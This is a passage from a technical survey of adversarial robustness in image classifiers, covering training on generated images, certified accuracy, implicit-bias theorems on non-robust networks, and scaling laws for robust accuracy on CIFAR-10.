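A simpler explanation is that generated images fill the gaps between the real ones, so the robust network trains on examples near more of the images it will have to classify. Gowal and colleagues state conditions under which training on generated images alone would give the best possible robust classifier. If the network's capacity is limited, it is enough that the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image and that the generator matches the real distribution exactly. If capacity is unlimited, the labelling classifier must still be right on every realistic image, but the generator only needs a nonzero probability of producing images near each realistic image, provided it never produces an adversarial example for the labelling classifier.

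Tests of the role of network capacity treated BigGAN's images as the real distribution. In one experiment, 99% of the training images came from the Gaussian fit and 1% from BigGAN. When this 1% covered all ten classes, the largest network's robust accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than the smallest's. When all training images came from BigGAN, every network had a robust error close to zero. A large network can thus partly make up for a poor generator if some of the images are realistic.

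The weaker conditions were meant to explain why even the Gaussian fit helps. For each class, Gowal and colleagues reduced each of the 5,000 images to 200 numbers, fitted a Gaussian to these numbers and drew 100,000 new images from it. The new images are extremely blurry, but training on a mix of 20% new and 80% real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

But the Gaussian fit doesn't meet the conditions. A Gaussian over all images would give some probability to every image, including the adversarial examples that surround most real images. If the Gaussian is over 200 numbers instead, it never produces the fine detail of real photographs, so it doesn't come near every realistic image. Its coverage is also poor in practice, since only 0.3% of the blurry images had a real image as their nearest neighbour.

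The 0.93-point gain is small enough to leave some doubt. It is the best result over several mixing shares, and the results of ten networks trained without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. But every share of real images between 50% and 90% gave some improvement. The blurry generated images may help mainly by limiting how much the network memorises the 50,000 real images.

Part of the gain from good generators also comes from reducing memorisation. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding a million generated images raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 45.29% to 63.50%, a gain of 18 points. Early stopping without generated images recovers 9 of those points. The other 9 remain when both networks are taken from their best point in training, so preventing late overfitting can't explain the whole gain.

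Wang and colleagues infer from the falling accuracy on training images that EDM produces many images that are hard to classify robustly. But training accuracy would also fall if the images were of average difficulty and too numerous to memorise. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones, and they doubt that image quality is the main reason the method works.

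### How much robustness carries over to real images

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues divide the problem into parts. They measure a classifier's *average robustness*, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier trained only on generated images, its value on real images is at least

- the average robustness on the generated training images,
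- minus the loss from those images to new generated images,
- minus the loss from generated images to real ones.

Training on more generated images reduces the first loss, which is ordinary overfitting. The second loss depends on the generator, so adding more images from the same generator can't eliminate it.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that the second loss is at most the *conditional Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions, provided that all classes are equally common in both. This distance is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing real images with generated images of the same class. Moving from an image to its partner changes the distance to the nearest misclassified image by at most the length of the move. If the average distance within pairs is 2/255 in the maximum norm, a classifier with an average robustness of 10/255 on generated images therefore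 has at least 8/255 on real ones.

The bound applies to every classifier but, like the results on class stability, concerns only an average distance. It also requires a generator close to the real distribution, which the generator has to learn from the same 50,000 images. The shortage of samples is now a problem for the generator rather than the classifier, and the generator appears to be less affected by it.

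Gowal and colleagues measured a similar loss in robust accuracy. They trained the small network only on generated images, then tested it on new generated images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. With a million BigGAN images, robust accuracy was about 95% on new BigGAN images but only 43% on real ones. BigGAN's images vary too little, so they are easy to classify robustly, and the network learns little about photographs from them. With a million DDPM images, robust accuracy was about 64% on new DDPM images and 58% on real ones.

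The network's robust error on new DDPM images was about 36%, even though it had trained on a million such images. Some of these errors may be due to wrong pseudo-labels. Still, the difference between generated and real images lowered robust accuracy by only 6 points, so it can't explain most of the network's errors on real photographs.

The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute for choosing a generator. A small network can tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly for every generator they tried, so its accuracy can't be used to rank them. They therefore let an adversary perturb the images before the network classifies them. As the perturbation radius grows, the network's accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the real and generated distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between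 this accuracy curve and the 50% line.

ARC correctly ranked the generators by how much robustness carried over, whereas FID did not. However, four times ARC is only a lower bound on the conditional Wasserstein distance, so a small value doesn't prove that a generator is close to the real data. Sehwag and colleagues improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.5 points using diffusion models as generators. Choosing the generated images that were hardest to tell from real ones raised accuracy further.

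### Gains in proven accuracy

Part of the measured gain could in principle come from networks that are harder to attack but no more robust. A gain in proven accuracy cannot arise this way, and Sehwag and colleagues report one of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, using randomized smoothing against Euclidean perturbations.

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested four network designs whose small Lipschitz constant allows a deterministic proof of robustness. They trained the networks on batches of 30% real images and 70% images generated by the diffusion model EDM.

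| Perturbations on CIFAR-10 | Best earlier proven accuracy | With generated images | Ordinary accuracy of the new network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maximum norm, 8/255 | 40.39% | 41.78% | 54.75% |
| Euclidean norm, 36/255 | 65.10% | 69.05% | 81.42% |

The 1.4-point gain in proven accuracy in the maximum norm is much smaller than the 13.6-point gain measured with attacks at the same radius. But the earlier record came from a SortNet network trained with dropout, which already limits memorisation. Without dropout, generated images raised SortNet's proven accuracy from 36.50% to 41.78% in the longest runs. The benefits of dropout and generated images thus partly overlap, and SortNet did slightly better with generated images alone than with both.

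Across all four designs, generated images helped most where a network trained without them had the largest difference between ordinary training and test accuracy. For SortNet, this difference was 4 points with dropout and 13 without. It nearly vanished with generated images, whether there were one, five or ten million of them. Training for more epochs helped more consistently than adding more images. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning rate schedule can change proven accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the smallest gains deserve some caution.

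SortNet's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but the guaranteed radius around its test images grew. LOT, the best Euclidean network, improved mainly by classifying more images correctly. Its ordinary accuracy rose by 4.8 points and its proven accuracy by 4.7, while its guaranteed radii stayed about the same.

Proven accuracy at 8/255 is still 29 points below the accuracy measured by attack. The two figures come from different networks, and the designs that allow a proof are much less accurate even without an adversary. The gap therefore does not mean that AutoAttack overestimates the robust accuracy of the best networks by 29 points.

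### Generators trained on other images

On CIFAR-10, researchers can fairly say that the gains need no outside images, because EDM and DDPM learned only from the training set. FID uses a network trained on ImageNet, but using it to choose among a handful of sampling settings can add very little outside information. On other datasets, generated images sometimes depend on outside data.

TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet that contains small photographs from 200 classes, with 100,000 of them for training. The small network had a robust accuracy of 21.56% without generated images. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% with images from an EDM trained only on the 100,000 training photographs, and to 31.30% with images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. About four fifths of the larger gain therefore required a generator trained on outside photographs. That generator may also have been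 trained on some of TinyImageNet's test images, since they come from ImageNet. The 26.66% that Gowal and colleagues had reported earlier also relied on a generator trained on ImageNet, so comparing it with the 23.40% would be misleading.

The small gain from the generator trained on TinyImageNet is hard to explain. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, yet a generator trained on its training set raised the small network's robust accuracy by about 7 points. TinyImageNet's images have four times as many pixels, which may make them harder to model, but nobody has isolated the cause.

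Results on full ImageNet are similarly ambiguous. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, five million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 44.44% to 45.30%. In a run half as long, the gain was 2.3 points. Huang and colleagues used four million generated images to raise the robust accuracy of two networks by 4.9 and 3.3 points, to 54.34% and 54.88%. Both networks started from DINOv3, which had already learned from a much larger collection of unlabelled images. Their higher robust accuracy is therefore due partly to outside photographs and partly to better generators.

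### The gap that remains on CIFAR-10

In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, the network trained without extra images had a robust error of 43% on CIFAR-10. The best network, trained with generated images but no additional photographs, had a robust error of 28%, about a third lower.

By 2021, the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy had shrunk from 28 to 23 points. Since then, both have risen by 6 points, so the gap has stayed at about 23. The newer generators seem to have helped networks recognise more images, but the share of images that networks recognise and an adversary can still make them misclassify has hardly changed. The same pattern appeared in the proven accuracy of LOT.

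The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is an imperfect measure, because researchers can shift it by changing the weight of the stability penalty in TRADES. When Wang and colleagues varied this weight for their small network, using a million generated images, the gap ranged from 27 to 30 points, but robust accuracy changed by only about 1 point. On CIFAR-100, their best network reached 75.22% ordinary accuracy, but the gap was still 33 points.

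## 2022–2026: ordinary training can miss a robust network that exists

When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, robust training improved, but ordinary training still gave no robustness. A shortage of images therefore can't explain why ordinary training fails. From 2022 on, theorists showed for small networks that ordinary gradient descent can converge to a network that is easy to fool even when a robust one also fits the data.

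### What gradient descent prefers

The theorems are about networks $f$ with one hidden layer, in which each neuron contributes a multiple of $\text{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$. A negative $b_j$ acts as a threshold, because the neuron outputs zero until $w_j\cdot x$ exceeds $|b_j|$. Usually many choices of weights fit the training labels, and the training procedure determines which one the network ends up with. Researchers call the procedure's tendency to reach some choices rather than others its *implicit bias*, because the loss doesn't specify it.

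The usual losses for classification keep falling as the outputs grow in the right direction. Once a network labels every training example correctly, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by enlarging the weights. The weights then grow without limit, and only their proportions settle. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that these proportions converge to a stationary point of the problem

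$$\min \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example},$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and thresholds. In other words, training favours small weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The result holds for *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the best solution.

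For a linear classifier, small weights with outputs of at least 1 mean a large Euclidean distance between the data and the boundary. This preference for small weights therefore helps robustness in a linear classifier, but it can reduce robustness in a network with a hidden layer.

### A case with 32 clusters

Suppose the data form 32 tight clusters in $d = 3072$ dimensions, 16 for each label. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{32}$ are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$. Any two centres are 78.4 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations longer than 39.2, half that distance, at every centre.

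Three networks that output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at every centre are:

- **Averaging.** One neuron adds up $\mu_j\cdot x/d$ over the 16 positive clusters, and another does the same for the negative ones. The output is the first minus the second.
- **Separate neurons.** Each cluster has its own neuron, $\text{ReLU}(\mu_j\cdot x/d)$, counted with the sign of its label.
- **Separate neurons with thresholds.** Each cluster has the neuron $\text{ReLU}(2\mu_j\cdot x/d - 1)$.

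| Network | Sum of squared weights and thresholds | Shortest perturbation that removes the correct answer at a centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 0.29 | 9.8 |
| Separate neurons | 1.15 | 13.4 |
| Separate neurons with thresholds | 64 | 27.7 |

(The first column assumes the cheapest split of each neuron's strength between the two layers. The averaging network can also use 32 neurons, 16 copies of each, without changing its sum.)

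An adversary can attack the averaging network at a positive centre by subtracting 1/32 of every positive centre and adding 1/32 of every negative one. This perturbation has length 9.8. It lowers the positive neuron's value from 1 to 0.5 and raises the negative neuron's value from 0 to 0.5, so a slightly longer perturbation flips the answer. In the network with thresholds, the same perturbation lowers the correct neuron's value from 1 to 0.94 and leaves all the others off.

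Random noise is much less harmful. A random vector as long as the centres typically changes each of the two averaging neurons by only 0.07, so the averaging network classifies noisy inputs well.

The sum of squared parameters is more than 200 times larger for the robust network than for the averaging network, mostly because of the robust network's thresholds. A training procedure biased toward small parameters is therefore unlikely to select the robust network.

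### The theorems

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens at every stationary point, whatever the width of the network. Their training points have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles, and neither label is rare. The number of points may be at most

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\neq j}|x_i\cdot x_j| + 1)},$$

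which is 1,024 for points exactly at right angles in 3,072 dimensions. A network with one neuron per point and suitable thresholds withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ on this data. But in every network that gradient flow can converge to, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ flips the answer on every training point.

The proof uses the form of the stationary points. Each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, and its threshold is the same sum with every point replaced by 1. A point therefore adds $d$ units to its own score through the weights, but only one unit through the threshold. Such small thresholds can't keep the other class's neurons firmly off. A small perturbation along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with its sign chosen to work against the label, turns them all on, and a slightly larger one changes the predicted class.

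The direction of the perturbation depends only on the training set, so the same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every training point and for every network that gradient flow could reach. Researchers had already seen both effects in trained image networks.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, or about 32,000 points for $d = 1000$, although their theorem covers only about $\sqrt d$. One perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped all the points with nearly the smallest output, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

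Robustness on the training points is weak evidence of robustness on new inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, therefore studied data drawn from $k$ Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. If the training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples and gradient flow reaches a small enough loss, the network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. The theorem again holds for any width, so the bias towards small weights also prevents harmful overfitting in networks with far more parameters than examples. But a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes the same networks misclassify almost all new inputs, even though there is a network with $k$ neurons that withstands perturbations of size $\sqrt d/8$.

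For tight clusters at right angles, Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the nearest training example. Both classify new inputs well, but only the nearest-neighbour rule withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Since this simple, fast method learns a robust classifier from the same examples, the task isn't computationally hard. Adding parameters, as the law of robustness would suggest, doesn't help gradient flow find a robust network either.

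The theorem needs about 12,400 dimensions to cover even 32 tight clusters at right angles to one another, and roughly 2,800 training examples are enough at that size. Its conditions also imply that a hyperplane can separate the two classes almost perfectly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to many more clusters, for which no hyperplane could separate the classes this well.

### Why the neurons learn averages

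The theorem of Frei and colleagues shows that the final network is sensitive to all the clusters at once, but it does not describe the individual neurons. Min and Vidal conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) that training from small initial weights leads to the averaging network. Li, Pan and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture in *Feature Averaging* (2024) for training that adjusts only the first layer. After a limited number of ordinary gradient steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to a multiple of the sum of all positive centres, and the same holds for negative neurons and negative centres.

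The example with 32 clusters shows why training favours the average of a class's centres over a single centre. While all weights are tiny, each neuron roughly turns towards the direction in which its total response to its class is largest. If the centres and the neuron's weights are scaled to length 1, a neuron pointing at one centre responds to that cluster with 1 and to the others with 0, for a total of 1. A neuron pointing along the average of 16 centres responds to each with 1/4, for a total of 4.

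This proof requires even more dimensions than that of Frei and colleagues, on the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for 10 clusters, ignoring constants. But Li, Pan and colleagues found the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the phenomenon doesn't seem to depend on having as many dimensions as the proof requires.

### Two remedies

Min and Vidal change the neurons. They replace $\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ with

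$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^q}{\lVert w\rVert_2^{\,q-1}},$$

which for inputs of length 1 equals the old response multiplied by the $(q-1)$-th power of the cosine between $w$ and $x$. The neuron therefore responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. With $q = 3$, the averaging neuron responds to each of its 16 clusters with only 1/64, for a total of 1/4. A neuron that points at a single centre still has a total of 1, so the preference reverses. With $q = 2$, the two tie.

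A network with one such neuron per cluster is robust without thresholds for any $q \ge 2$. An adversary who adds 1/32 of each of the 16 negative centres raises the combined response of the corresponding neurons to 1/2 if they are ordinary neurons, but to only 1/64 if $q = 2$. Min and Vidal prove that this network tolerates perturbations up to nearly half the distance between two centres, which is the best possible. They conjecture that training finds this network for $q \ge 3$, and support the conjecture with a partial analysis and experiments. If $q$ is too large, the neurons hardly respond to anything and training stalls. On real datasets, networks with one hidden layer were much more robust with the new neurons than with ReLU.

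The other remedy has a complete proof but requires knowing which cluster each training example belongs to. Li, Pan and colleagues use these clusters as labels instead of the classes and train a network to tell all $k$ clusters apart. They add up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a two-class answer. Gradient descent aligns every neuron with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

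Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this outcome. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly but is still easy to fool, because each cluster's neuron also responds, half as strongly, to all the other clusters of its class. Gradient descent doesn't arrive at this network. Its implicit bias, which leads to non-robust networks when training uses two labels, therefore helps produce a robust one when training uses $k$ labels.

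An experiment on images tested the idea by merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. One network was trained on the two group labels and another on the original ten. When both had to choose between the two groups, the network trained on ten labels was more robust. The result was similar on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two groups.

However, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 uses ten labels and still produces networks that are easy to fool. If averaging is the cause there too, it must happen within the classes, for example across different kinds and poses of dogs. Li, Pan and colleagues cite studies in which labels for the parts of objects made recognition systems considerably more robust, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

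### Does adversarial training find the robust network?

All of these theorems are about training on unperturbed examples. In the 32-cluster case, a perturbation of 9.8 is enough to make the averaging network misclassify examples, so adversarial training with a perturbation radius of 15 would give that network a high loss. The network with thresholds would keep a low loss. Successful adversarial training could therefore not end at the averaging network. Gradient descent might still get stuck elsewhere, because the loss of a network with a hidden layer can have many local minima.

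For simpler models, recent theorems show that adversarial training reaches the robust solution. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for linear classifiers with the logistic loss and an adversary limited in the maximum norm, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. An earlier proof required steps that shrink exponentially in $\sqrt d$, or about $10^{-24}$ for $d = 3072$ if the constant in the exponent is 1. The new analysis allows larger steps and gives a faster rate of convergence. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, under several assumptions, gradient flow on the last layer of a linear transformer approaches the best possible robust error.

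In both cases the adversarial loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima. The cluster problem with ReLU neurons lacks this property, and these proofs don't carry over to it. Li, Pan and colleagues mention a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adversarial training "purifies" the features a network has learned, but that theory assumes different data, in which each input combines a few hidden features.

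### How much this explains about photographs

The fragility in the theorems could be of a realistic size, even though photographs don't form round clusters at right angles and image classifiers have many layers. With $k$ clusters, the perturbation that defeats the averaging network is about $1/\sqrt k$ of the length of a data vector. By the same rough estimate as for the law of robustness, the usual perturbation on CIFAR-10 is about an eighth of that length. Averaging over 64 clusters would make a network this fragile, and ten classes would contain about that many clusters if each had six or seven varieties.

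The nearest-neighbour rule is robust on the clustered data, so those data contain enough information for a robust classifier, and the failure in the theorems is a weakness of ordinary training. The rule isn't known to be robust on photographs, but the theorems don't limit what other training methods or classifiers could achieve on images.

These results also don't explain the failures that remain after adversarial training. In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, the trained network is not robust on its own training points, whereas the network that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 was robust on most of its training images and failed mainly on new ones.

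## 2024–2026: what data, model size and computing power achieve together

More generated images, larger networks and longer training had each raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but most experiments varied only one at a time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues varied all three together and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a network's performance from its size and training data. Their formula implies that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%.

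### The formula and the runs behind it

Bartoldson and colleagues trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used TRADES with a ten-step attack. The images had seven quality levels, with FIDs from 1.65 (the best) to 35.5. With few exceptions, a network was trained on each image only once. They then measured each network's loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step attack at the usual radius of 8/255.

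For a network with $p$ parameters, trained on $n$ generated images with an FID of $F$, the fitted loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{n^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a minimum loss that neither can reduce. Lower-quality images raise this minimum, and adding more of them helps less. A linear fit to the same experiments gives a robust accuracy of about $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss.

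Training takes about $7822\,pn$ arithmetic operations, compared with roughly $6\,pn$ for a language model trained on $n$ words or word pieces. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine, because the search for perturbations runs the network many times per image. Most of the rest arises because convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in the image.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main coefficients to 40 runs on the best images, and the two exponents of $1+F$ to runs on three other sets of images. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two sets they had kept out of the fit. They also left networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images out of the fit, because these did worse than the formula predicts. The formula also fits poorly if the worst images are included.

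### Doubling the network or doubling the data

Wang and colleagues' record network of 2023 had 267 million parameters and saw about 100 million images during training. For images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 70.8%. The formula predicts these effects of changing the network or the data:

| Change | Compute | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain |
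| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1× | 70.8% | – |
| twice the parameters | 2× | 71.5% | 0.7 points |
| twice the images | 2× | 72.0% | 1.2 points |
| twice the images, half the parameters | 1× | 71.1% | 0.3 points |

The network was therefore too large for the amount of data it was trained on. When Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with only 79 million parameters on more images, it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the record. According to the formula, the best way to use a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and images at about the same rate.

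Their best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. This 20-point gap is smaller than the gap of roughly 23 points in earlier record networks. Training took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, seven times as many as Wang and colleagues' run.

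The formula predicts 73.6% for this network, but that is accuracy under the 40-step attack, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The network therefore did about a point better than predicted. The real photographs in its training data may explain this, since the runs used to fit the formula trained only on generated images. An error of one point is still good for a run with almost six times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

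### How far the curve can be trusted

With perfect images ($F = 0$) and unlimited parameters and data, the loss falls to its floor of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. At the best image quality in the experiments, the ceiling is 83.7%. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 370 times as much compute. A thousand times the compute of the best run would raise robust accuracy by 5 to 6 points at the same image quality.

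Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024. The estimate is very sensitive to the target because accuracy barely rises with more computing power at that level. With perfect images, the formula gives about $10^{28}$ operations for 88% and about $10^{31}$ for 89%, and it never reaches 90%.

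The formula is also extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit it. At $10^{30}$ operations, its recommended allocation is about 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images, roughly 9,000 times the largest network and 450,000 times the largest dataset in the fit. The fitted runs have robust accuracies from about 56% to 71% according to the formula, and the gap between the best run and the predicted ceiling is larger than that whole range.

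Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two other formulas to their runs, one of which is a power law without a floor. For images with an FID of 1.76 and $10^{25}$ operations, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, the main formula 0.61 and the third formula 0.63. The line that converts loss to accuracy gives 88%, 80% and 79%, respectively. These predictions differ by nearly ten points at a budget 100,000 times smaller than $10^{30}$ operations. The power law's predicted loss is below the main formula's floor for these images, so the runs don't establish that a floor exists.

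The conversion line also fails for losses below 0.34, where it gives accuracies above 100%. And an FID of zero doesn't guarantee that a generator can produce unlimited new photographs, since memorised training images score well too.

The formula is useful for planning a run ten times larger than the last one, but I would not use it to argue that robust accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

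Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether a ceiling below 100% makes sense by examining the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions, marking their confidence as low or high, and then classified the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also classified the attacked versions.

On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they were also right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

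Some attacked images no longer look like their labeled class. An attack on a picture of a horse, for example, produced an image that people could take for a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, as invalid. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

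The often-quoted figure of 10% is the average human error, which is slightly larger than the share of invalid images. The attack does not cause all of this error, because the participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 original images. These images are tiny, and the participants had no special training.

In other respects, the study may overestimate human accuracy. AutoAttack optimized the perturbations to fool the network, and perturbations optimized to fool people might fool them more often. The researchers also didn't show participants the 7,371 images that the network got right. Some of these may have an invalid version within the allowed radius that the attack didn't find. Three people from one team are too few to settle these questions, and Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images online as a public quiz to collect more answers.

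### A flawed test, inefficient methods or a general barrier

The best network's robust accuracy is 26 points below 100%. Invalid images can explain only part of this shortfall. Without them, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%, so the gap between them stays at 17 points.

Invalid images also don't prove that no classifier can score above 90% on the benchmark. The benchmark counts the original label as correct for every perturbed image, so a classifier that answers "horse" for the horse image that now looks like a dog gets it right. A classifier can do this as long as no actual dog picture is too close, and the measured distances between CIFAR-10 images are large enough to allow it. However, a classifier that always agrees with people can't reach 100%. The study therefore shows that the benchmark is a poor measure of what we want from a classifier.

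The remaining 17 points could be due to inefficient methods. Bartoldson and colleagues gained almost a point without using more compute by choosing a better network size, so earlier methods wasted compute. Their formula describes one family of networks with one training method, and a different method could follow a different curve. If the loss above the floor fell twice as fast with compute from their best run onwards, the same reduction would take about $4\times10^{25}$ operations instead of $10^{30}$.

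The 17 points could also reflect a barrier that applies to every method. We can't tell such a barrier from one method's inefficiency by fitting a curve to that method alone, even if the fit is close. People's answers don't settle the question either, because human vision is only weak evidence that a robust classifier is learnable.

### Newer records and cheaper training

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) claimed a record 75.28% by modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. Their method replaces every internal value close to its average with that average. Small changes to such a value then have no effect, which leaves less for an adversary to exploit. But the replacement also hides the gradient that most attacks follow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists only 73.10% for the modified network, because an attack that substitutes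 a usable gradient for the hidden one fools the network more often than AutoAttack does. The modification therefore gives no demonstrated gain over the original network's 73.71%, which still ranked first in April 2026.

According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 networks in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list all date from 2018 to 2024. The list may be missing newer results, so progress didn't necessarily stop in 2024.

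One of these is a vision transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025. By their own measurement with AutoAttack, it reaches 74.97%. (The transformer with 71.31% that Huang and colleagues used for comparison was a smaller network from the same work.) The compute figures below are estimates from published network sizes, operation counts and training speeds:

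| Network | Parameters | Images seen in training | Compute (Wang and colleagues = 1) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 1 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Convolutional, Bartoldson and colleagues | 79 million | about 340 million | 1 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Convolutional, Bartoldson and colleagues | 366 million | 500 million | 7 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
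| Small transformer | about 90 million | 100 million | 0.6 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large transformer | about 300 million | 500 million | 9 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The scaling law predicts that going from seven to nine units of compute should add about 0.3 points, but the large transformer is 1.3 points better. The new architecture therefore seems to add about one point, if stronger attacks confirm the measurement. The transformer was trained on only 50 million different generated images and used each about eight times. The scaling law assumes that images are not repeated, so it may overestimate how many different images a network needs.

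In the transformer experiments, tripling the compute by using a larger network added 0.9 points, and tripling it by training longer added 1.2. Longer training was the slightly better use of compute, as in the formula.

Searching for perturbations in one step instead of ten also saves compute. During one-step training, however, a network can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that had failed in half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs failed, and robust accuracy under a strong attack was 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for a standard multi-step method.

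These were small networks trained without the huge sets of generated images, so the reduction in compute may not carry over to the best networks. Even if it does, the gain would be small. In Bartoldson and colleagues' training, the search for perturbations takes 21 of every 27 units of compute. Removing the search entirely would cut training compute by a factor of 4.5, and the scaling law predicts that 4.5 times as much compute would improve their best network by about 1.6 points.

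*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) reports that adding noise and smoothing filters to a network lowers the compute needed for a given robust accuracy. It fits accuracy as a straight line in the logarithm of compute. A straight line never levels off, so the fit can't show whether accuracy stops rising before 90%, the preprint's figure for the human level. The comparison also relies on AutoAttack, which overestimated the robustness of Amini and colleagues' network by 2 points.

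### Other datasets and other kinds of attack

Results on other image datasets are compatible with slow progress, but they don't test the formula because they are single results from different networks, and testing a scaling law requires runs that vary size and data systematically. On CIFAR-100, the best entry in RobustBench in April 2026 was still Wang and colleagues' network from 2023, with 42.66%. The large transformer reaches 44.07%. On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues started from a transformer with 59.56% and report 62.12% after modifying it, which needs the same caution as their CIFAR-10 result.

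*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that, across many large pretrained vision models, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate of successful attacks by about 13 percentage points. But the study averages over random perturbations, masks, added objects and other changes, which are easier to withstand than the worst perturbation within a fixed radius. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because the fitted line reaches a success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters.

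For text, the compute needed for robustness may grow more slowly than the compute needed to train the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training language models of different sizes needed before an attack on a spam classifier succeeded at most 10% of the time. The compute for this grew roughly as $p^{0.6}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute. The test used one attack, fixed at 128 steps, so resisting a stronger attack could take more compute. When trained against a weaker attack instead, no model of any size reached the 10% target.

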